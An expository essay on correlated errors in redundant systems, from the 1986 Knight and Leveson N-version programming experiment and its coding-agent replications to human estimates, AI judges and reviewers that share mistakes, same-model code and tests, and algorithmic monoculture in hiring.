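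## Independently written programs, and how independent people's errors are

A second person's opinion helps only if that person makes different mistakes. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether people do, while studying N-version programming, the practice behind the Eckhardt–Lee model. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the document that states what the program must do, and the versions vote, in the hope that they fail independently. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a colleague had proposed the practice in 1978.

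Some engineers used two versions of a program to detect errors instead of taking a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a system on the Airbus A310 in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways used a system that turned signals red when two programs gave different outputs. Neither system would have detected an error that both of its programs made in the same way.

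### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes. To test this, they had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checks radar points against fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

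Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each got its own set, because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 yes-or-no results differed from a reference program's. The reference program had already gone through several million tests.

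Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. From the programs' individual failure rates, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more independent programs would have failed together on 127 inputs, and three or more on fewer than one. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and three or more on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

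Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use. Other programmers, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

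The programmers' different backgrounds did little to prevent common faults. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment showed it was ambiguous. Their leading explanations were that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, and that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult.

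Voting still removed most of the failures. The paper's counts imply that an average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, while an average group of three failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have failed on about one.

### The dispute over the 1986 experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. Almost five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply gives one side of the argument, but it quotes the critics at length.

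The critics claimed that their own experiments had produced different results. In one of these, teams at UCLA wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. The UCLA study did not report failure rates, so it could not test whether the versions failed independently.

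*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in the 27 programs. It explains the joint failures by the functions that the programs compute for a given input, rather than by matching lines of faulty code. Two programmers can therefore make quite different mistakes and their programs can still fail on the same awkward case.

The critics also blamed the students' working methods, objecting that the programs were class projects, that the students worked alone, and that 200 tests were too few for a safety-critical system. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The failure rates support their defense of the programs' quality. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA study of 18 programs, although that study may have used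 harder inputs. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the specification for the six-language study was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

NASA ran an experiment to test whether a stricter process would have prevented the joint failures. Four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results, and its co-authors include both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. According to the reply, the failures were again not independent.

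The dependence seems to have been weaker in the NASA experiment, however. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed on about 0.01% of inputs, or somewhat less if some programs were more reliable than others. The groups therefore failed at least twice as often as independent programs would have, compared with more than 30 times as often in the 1986 experiment. The size of the problem depends on the program and on how people develop it.

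Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent in one application. They objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, but didn't conclude that it was useless. The American aviation regulator's standard for critical systems means, in practice, no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for it to be taken as given.

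### Coding agents write the same program

N-version programming was too expensive for most software, since N versions take roughly N times the work. Language models have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus therefore repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They used 23 models in five of these systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

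This produced 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification and, like the students, 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers. Their programs also had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Most of the other 21 attempts produced no usable program or crashed immediately. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million new inputs.

Twenty-seven programs never failed, but the others tended to fail together. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. This ratio understates the tendency because about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures come from pairs that include a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Within each language, the expected number of joint failures under independence is between 3 and 24, and the researchers counted 419. Shape of Code gives slightly different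 counts, 424 to 426, which lead to the same conclusion.

Most of the joint failures came from a single mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form an obtuse triangle, the circle whose diameter is the longest side is smaller and still contains them. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and most of them failed on the same 419.

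The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Changing the company therefore helped only a little, except for Codex, whose eleven accepted programs never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The clearest ambiguity is in two conditions about angles, where a program can measure the angle directly or subtract the remaining angle from a full turn. Near the threshold, the two methods give different results at limited precision. The circle conditions seem hard rather than ambiguous, since the specification asks whether the points fit inside a circle and the programs calculated a different circle. A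 clearer specification might prevent both kinds of fault, but only if its author knew which parts the agents would get wrong.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all. An average program failed on 387 inputs in a million, and an average group of three failed on 131. If every program failed independently with probability 0.000387, two particular programs would fail together with probability 0.000387². A group of three contains three pairs, which gives 3 × 0.000387² = 0.00000045, or 0.45 failures per million. Using the programs' actual, unequal failure rates lowers this to about 0.31. Three agents' programs therefore failed about 300 to 400 times as often as three independent ones would have.

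Even so, voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds. Much of this reduction came from outvoting the worst program, since the other programs averaged only 173 failures each. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so their majority was always right. Only the other 1,548 groups contained two or more imperfect programs whose failures never coincided.

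Ron and colleagues regard their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. For this specification, any one of the accepted Codex programs would have done as well as the 68% of groups that never failed and better than the rest, though nobody could have known that in advance. The experiment covers one program of a few hundred lines and made only one attempt at each combination of model, system and language. Another run could therefore produce more or fewer programs with the geometric mistake, and so quite different totals.

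### Twelve models and 224 problems

In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompting strategies, about 200,000 programs in total. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests, as an engineer would reject a version that obviously doesn't work.

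They then let groups of three or five programs vote on every test. A group solved a problem only if its majority passed all the tests. Single programs solved 88% of their problems, groups of three 90%, and groups of five 91%. Groups of five gained about three percentage points over single programs, but would have gained roughly seven if the programs had failed independently. They therefore achieved 0.44 of the gain expected under independence, and groups of three achieved 0.43.

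The result depended mainly on which models wrote the programs:

| How the programs in a group were alike | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

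All twelve models gained more when grouped with other models than when grouped with their own further attempts. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one of the three prompting strategies told the models to produce unconventional solutions. In the experiments on repeated sampling, different prompts also did little to make copies' errors differ.

Even different models often failed the same tests. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often on ordinary inputs than they would if their failures were independent, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The calculation treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, so part of the excess may arise because some tests are harder than others, as in the comparisons of models on exam questions.

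Groups that combined GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, the best pair of models, solved 97% of their problems, while GPT-OSS-120B alone solved 98%. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved the largest share of its possible gain, 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Choosing models by measured correlation therefore helps, but not enough to replace one very good model.

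Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed for the same reason. They looked only at totals such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Because one fault can cause different failures, a set of programs can look more varied in testing than it is. The 1986 experiment had found the reverse, with different faults leading to the same failures.

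The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard. The twelve models do not include the strongest of 2026, and newer models may achieve a different share of the gain. Contest problems have precise specifications, and a vaguer task would probably give the models more chances to misunderstand it in the same way.

### How independent people's guesses are

Programs take weeks to write, so few experiments have compared many people's programs. Psychologists have more data on estimates, which people can make in seconds. They can ask one person the same question twice and compare the benefit of averaging those two guesses with the benefit of averaging two people's guesses.

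Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess the answers to the same factual questions twice. A second guess made immediately was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person. A second guess made three weeks later was worth about a third as much. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answer and some of the reasons behind it.

Averaging two estimates improves on choosing one of them at random only when the true value lies between them. Suppose an event happened in 1800. Guesses of 1750 and 1830 are off by 50 and 30 years, and their average, 1790, is off by 10. Guesses of 1750 and 1770 average to 1760, which is off by 40, the same as the average of their errors.

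Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. About half of the students later simply made a second estimate. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate based on those reasons. The researchers also paired each student's first estimates with those of another student. They compared the average of each pair of estimates with the first estimate alone:

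| Second estimate | Gain in accuracy from averaging | True date lies between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply asked again | 0.3 percentage points | 7.9% |
| Same person, after looking for reasons to be wrong | 4.1 percentage points | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 percentage points | 17.6% |

Reconsidering a guess brought more than half of the benefit of asking someone else. It helped 36 of the 50 students who tried it and made 12 less accurate. Critics later argued that its advantage over simply being asked again came from how the study measured accuracy, because people who are asked again often repeat their first answer exactly. They found no advantage for reconsidering when they used measures that this repetition doesn't affect. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) still defended averaging several estimates from one person. The dispute doesn't affect the finding that another person's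 guess helped most.

The table also suggests that people's errors are far from independent. If each person were equally likely to guess too early or too late, independently of the others, the true date would lie between two people's guesses half the time. It did so only 17.6% of the time. Students who know little about an event probably guess a date near the middle of the period, which would be too late for most sixteenth-century events and too early for most nineteenth-century ones. The language models in the Fermi study similarly overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

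People also become less independent when they can see each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 people on simple estimation tasks. Learning what others had guessed made the estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. The true value was then more often at the edge of the group's range, which made the spread of estimates a misleading guide to the truth. The participants also became more confident.

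Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same when copies of a model debated each other. Social influence does not always do this much harm, and they cite work showing that its effect depends on who can see whose estimates. But a committee whose members discuss a case before they vote has lost some of the independence that makes people useful as second opinions.

### People and models on the same task

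The two experiments on the anti-missile program allow an unusually close comparison, because people and AI agents worked from the same specification and their programs ran on a million inputs each:

| | Students' programs | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
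| The same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.31 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but they were less reliable in groups because voting removed about 95% of the students' failures and 66% of the agents'. The average error correlation ρ between two programs was about 0.02 for the students and at least 0.11 for the agents. The agents' lower bound follows from their groups of three failing on 131 inputs per million, which requires two programs to fail together on at least 44 inputs per million on average.

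Both correlations are much lower than those in the Fermi and multiple-choice studies. Programs that have passed 200 tests rarely fail, so they have few opportunities to fail together, and in each experiment a single program caused more than half of the failures. The two correlations are more useful for comparing people with agents than as individual figures.

That difference could still have other causes. The students could debug their programs until they passed, while the agents' rejected programs were excluded. The two experiments used different reference programs and different random inputs. The anti-missile specification has also been public for about forty years, so some of the models may have learned from solutions or discussions of it. The agents' result depends heavily on one geometric mistake, without which the groups would almost never have failed.

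The comparison also involves 23 models, not copies of one. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups from one model achieve much less of the possible gain than mixed groups, so copies would probably do worse than the agents in the table. No people solved the 224 contest problems under the same conditions, so that study can't measure the gap between copies and people.

For numerical estimates the evidence is even less direct. Herzog and Hertwig's students gained 0.3 points when asked again, which resembles asking another copy of a model, and 7.1 points when they combined their estimates with another student's. In a study of models answering Fermi problems, thirty copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Groups of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of those models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers formed was significantly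 better than copies of its best member. The students were estimating dates, and their study measured gains differently, so subtracting one study's figures from the other's wouldn't give the size of a human advantage.

Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and language models the same standard tests of creativity. Answers from different models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did. This is evidence that people produce more varied ideas, but it does not measure how often they make the same mistake, because creative answers are not right or wrong.

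The human figures come almost entirely from students, whose errors may be more independent than those of the people AI would replace. Knight and Leveson thought it plausible that students' programs contain more random errors than professionals' programs. Professionals who trained in the same field and follow the same standards could share more of their mistakes, but the experiments described here included too few professionals to tell.

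## Models that grade or review other models

In a review, one worker checks what another has produced and only approved work goes through, whereas in a vote several workers answer the same question. Language models now both produce work and review it, for example by writing and reviewing code or by answering test questions and grading the answers. Like a vote, a review works only if the workers make different mistakes.

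### A reviewer with the author's mistakes

Suppose an author makes errors on 100 of 1,000 items. A reviewer approves all the correct items and misses 20% of errors, wherever they occur. It misses 20 of the author's errors, so 2% of the items contain an undetected error. Now suppose that the author and the reviewer have learned some of the same false things, and the reviewer misses 80% of the author's errors. Then 8% of the items contain an undetected error.

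Extra copies of the reviewer would catch only the errors that it misses by chance. If 75 of 80 undetected errors come from shared false beliefs, those 75 will get through no matter how many copies read the work.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula for how often two versions of a program fail together to an author and a reviewer. The rate at which the author makes an error and the reviewer misses it is the author's error rate times the reviewer's miss rate, plus the covariance of the two. In the paper's example, this is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.08.

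Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem by planting errors that don't depend on the author, then dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own errors by its miss rate on the planted ones. The ratio is 1 if the author and reviewer are independent, and 80/20 = 4 in the example. The ratio describes a particular author and reviewer, so the same reviewer can be independent of one author and not of another. Ghanem also suggests that a model's errors as programmer, defender and tester of the same software are correlated, but calls this a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three roles at once.

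### How often models catch their own errors

A model can recognise many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, took 89 programs whose vulnerabilities a theorem prover had confirmed and gave each one back to the model that wrote it. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21.3%). They had the knowledge to avoid the flaws they caught but had not applied it while writing, much as models in the car-wash studies could often state the fact they had ignored.

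However, this test was favourable because the prompt asked specifically for security flaws and every program had one. The result doesn't show how well a model finds its own errors when nobody knows what kind to look for. Calculating Ghanem's ratio would also require the miss rate on flaws that the model didn't write.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of defects that both reported by the number that at least one reported. The overlap was 52.2% for reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models, so a second review by the same model still finds new defects, and one by a different model finds somewhat more. The measure excludes the defects that both reviews missed, which matter most for redundancy.

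When errors are planted in a paper, the ones reviewers miss can be counted too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used astrophysics papers with planted errors and compared which errors six AI reviewing systems detected. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two systems with the same prompt, one a single call to a model and the other an agent with tools, had a correlation of 0.48. The systems detected overlapping but far from identical sets of errors, so several of them would find more errors than one. The study doesn't show whether a reviewer misses the errors its own model would make as an author.

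### Judges that favour similar models

Researchers often use a language model as a judge because grading thousands of answers by hand is slow. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with their leaderboard data. They took the most accurate model from each company, or from each architecture on Hugging Face, and used its answers as the key for grading every other model.

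The judge then counts an answer as right whenever the two models agree. It gives credit for any mistake they share and takes credit away when the other model is right and the judge is wrong. Here is an illustration with 100 questions and a judge that gets 80 of them right:

| Model being judged | Right answers | Of these, judge was wrong | Same wrong answer as judge | Score from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
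| Weaker, unrelated | 60 | 5 | 9 | 64 |
| Equally weak, related | 60 | 2 | 16 | 74 |
| Flawless | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often greater for models that shared the judge's company or architecture. A judge of this kind is least useful for assessing models better than itself, because it cannot score a model higher than the share of questions on which the two agree. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers.

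Real judges usually read an answer and decide whether to accept it, so they may recognise an answer they wouldn't have produced. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge (the CAPA metric). The judges graded the other answers without an answer key.

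Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

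Part of that correlation arises because better models deserve higher marks and are also more similar to good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. It was at most 0.45 for the four judges with 32 billion weights or more and at least 0.60 for the five smaller ones. Larger judges therefore seem less biased, though all showed some bias.

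Shared mistakes are a natural explanation, but Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores. To show that, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it worse. The judges date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how strong the bias is in the models of late 2026. It does show that choosing a judge from another company isn't enough to avoid the bias, because the judges also favoured similar models from outside their own family.

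### Panels of judges

A panel of different judges might cancel out each judge's bias. Kohli (2026) tested this at Apple in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four tests of 1,000 items each. In two tests, the judges decided whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two hypotheses based on a short text. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and the majority label counted as the right answer. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses.

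| Test | Effective number of votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three labels) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (three labels) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (two responses) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three text tests, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones, and the panel was 8 to 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been. The panel was about as good as its best member on MNLI and worse on the other tests. It still beat the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI.

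Unanimity was also weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A person who reviewed only disputed cases would miss these 29 errors.

Changing the panel or its instructions made little difference. Five judges already gave an effective number of 1.96. Seven judges, one from each family, gave only 1.93, because Kohli picked the best from each family and the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The three most correlated pairs each matched judges from two different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. New wording, a different order of labels and a higher temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy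 to 69.2%.

These figures depend partly on what counts as an error. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so nine models with the same defensible minority reading would all be marked wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. The shortfall also depends on the baseline, as Jo and colleagues argued about other comparisons. To allow for difficulty, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed, which explained 13% to 34% of the shortfall when the groups were narrow. A better measure of difficulty might explain more, because an item can be hard for models and easy for people. The comparison with the best single judge does not need such a baseline.

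Copies of one judge can be about as redundant as Kohli's panel. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. Sixteen votes from one model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. When a model was given two different prompts, both sets of sixteen votes were unanimous on 36 tests, and the two sets picked the same version every time. Yet each set agreed with the actual results only slightly more than chance, at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

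Combining the votes in better ways helps only a little. Kohli weighted the judges by accuracy and tried a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Comparing the reasons behind the answers can do more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with small models of 3 to 8 billion weights in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their program finds the step at which two lines of reasoning diverge and has a model judge only that step, without treating the number of supporters as evidence.

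Across four ways of organising the models, majority voting averaged 56.0% to 56.7%, and an ordinary model judge did about the same. The program averaged 58.8% to 59.9%. On grade-school word problems where the majority was wrong but some model was right, the program found the right answer 65% of the time. Yang and colleagues trained its judge on examples with known answers, and the method works only when the models disagree.

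### Checks of a different kind

A program that passes a test has produced the expected output, whether or not its logic looks plausible to a reader. The test result doesn't depend on what a judge learned in training, so there is less reason to expect both to be wrong on the same program. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) measured how much such a check adds to a panel of judges.

Seven models wrote 3,241 programs for 463 short problems. Seven other models read the programs without running them and voted on whether each was correct. Shu determined which programs were actually correct by running a full set of tests. Shu then replaced the vote of one randomly chosen judge with the result of running only a fifth of the tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

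Replacing one vote can change a seven-judge panel's result only when the panel splits 4–3, which happened on 525 programs. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on these programs and could not change on the rest, so an average over all the programs understates the gain on close votes. With nine judges, the gain on one-vote splits was 10.4 points, and with seven judges on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems, it was 23.3 points.

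The gain is confined to split votes because the check had only one vote. Shu's figures imply that on the other programs the tests were right about 89% of the time and the panel about 86%. These programs accounted for 370 of the panel's 569 errors, and replacing a single vote could never correct those errors. If the check always replaced a judge in the majority, accuracy reached 85.6%, compared with 87.6% for the tests alone and 87.2% for the best single judge. The tests took 49 milliseconds to run, while one judge's vote took 5.7 seconds.

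Some of the gain probably came from the judges' strictness. Shu's check was part of the test set that defined correctness, so it could never reject a correct program, while the judges rejected many. Shu's error rates imply that about 79% of the programs with a 4–3 vote were correct. Accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate as using the tests, which classified 81.7% correctly. The LiveCodeBench results are better evidence that tests detect faults, although they include only 113 split votes. Only 70% of those programs were correct, and the partial tests classified 99.3% of them correctly.

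In one case, four of the seven judges read a program and rejected it, although running it produced the expected numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 had written the program to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It used the formula 18 × 10^(n−2) for n above 1, which is correct. For two digits the formula gives 18, which counts the ten numbers from 10 to 19 and the eight from 21 to 91 that end in 1. One of the four judges rejected the program after deriving a different formula.

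Factual claims can be checked against sources, much as a program can be checked by running it. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of model judges that approve the same falsified claims when they have no sources to consult. It estimates when such a shared mistake is likely and has those approvals checked against sources. The text of a source doesn't depend on what the judges learned, although a model still has to find the right passage and read it correctly.

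People can provide a different kind of check. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same items would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their own majority defined the right answers. Ghanem points out, however, that people who read the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of it, just as people's estimates became more alike in experiments where they saw each other's answers.

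### One model writing the code and the tests

A test compares a program's output with an expected answer. If the same model writes the program and chooses the expected answer, both can contain the same mistake. In the anti-missile experiment with coding agents, many programs used the circle that passes through three points when they should have used the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5, so these programs would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. An agent that made the same mistake when writing a test would expect that answer, and the program would pass.

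*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure. Giving the tests to a separate agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's misinterpretation by reading its code, explanations or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may misread the requirement in the same way.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) shows that models reading faulty code can treat a bug as intended behaviour and write tests that require it. Most tests that pass on the faulty version, however, also pass on the corrected one, so they neither require the bug nor detect it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also lists as a central problem that a test's expected results can match the behaviour of faulty code.

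Models can write useful tests for other people's code. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) gives the example of a function in the video downloader youtube-dl that reads subtitle times. The human-written test covered ordinary times and a few invalid ones. A model's test added malformed inputs such as ".5s" and "10..5s", and several of these exposed failures that the function had not reported. A review needs the author and the tester to have different blind spots, as they did here.

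A written specification from outside the model gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, a reviewing model can only check the code against itself. This is a hypothesis rather than a measured result. Ghanem notes that a mistake in the specification passes every check that relies on it, so someone who knows what the software is for has to review the specification too.

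Researchers do not yet know how much it matters which model does the testing. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes an experiment in which one model creates faulty versions of programs, and researchers run them against checks written by the same model and by another. If the model's own checks missed more faults than the other model's, users would have reason to treat a model that tests its own work as having a conflict of interest.

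## Many decision-makers relying on one algorithm

Many employers, banks and colleges may buy the same software to rank applicants, though each makes its own decisions, unlike workers in a vote or a review, who try to get one decision right. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which lets one disease destroy a whole harvest. Each employer may choose better people with the shared algorithm than without it, but the employers together may choose worse ones, or every firm may make the same mistake about one applicant. This harm differs from a loss of redundancy because the decisions are separate.

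Early warnings were mostly that a shared algorithm would improve decisions in normal times but fail for all its users at once when a shock changed conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even without a shock.

### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Nobody can observe a candidate's true value to an employer. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

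Here is a small case that uses one of the paper's two ways of generating imperfect rankings, the Mallows model. Candidates A, B and C are worth 100, 50 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by an accuracy number φ. If φ is 2, the correct order ABC has a probability of 8/21, ACB and BAC have 4/21 each, BCA and CAB have 2/21 each, and CBA has 1/21. A firm's private ranking therefore puts A first 57.1% of the time. Let the vendor's ranking have a φ of 2.15, so that it puts A first 59.5% of the time. The average values of the people hired are:

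| Rankings used | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 71.4 | 52.7 | 124.1 |
| First shared, second private | 73.3 | 51.6 | 124.9 |
| First private, second shared | 71.4 | 53.9 | 125.3 |
| Both shared | 73.3 | 50.0 | 123.3 |

Each firm has to choose a ranking before it knows whether it will hire first. If its rival uses a private ranking, the shared one is better in either position. If its rival uses the shared ranking, a firm that does the same gains 1.9 when it hires first and loses 1.6 when it hires second. That is a gain on average, so each firm chooses the shared ranking whatever the other does. Together they then hire people worth 123.3, compared with 124.1 if both had used private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

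The firm that hires second bears the loss. If it uses the same list as the first firm, it gets the second name, whereas its own ranking may put the best remaining candidate first. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that wants to hire two people. After hiring its first choice, the committee can take the second name on its list or meet again the next day and make a new, independent ranking. It should meet again if its rankings follow the Mallows model.

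Their theorem depends on two conditions, both of which always hold in the Mallows model. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is worth more on average than the second name on that list. The other is that the second firm does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off.

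The proof finds the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would do equally well, on average, with the shared ranking or its own. By the second condition, that average result is worse than the one it gets when both firms use their own rankings. The averages change smoothly with accuracy, so if the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than this, each firm will strictly prefer it, but both will be worse off than if both used their own.

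### The size of the loss

In the small case, this happens only when the shared ranking's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22, and the total value falls by less than 1%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better using its own ranking. Above it, the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of a second judgement, and both firms gain from sharing.

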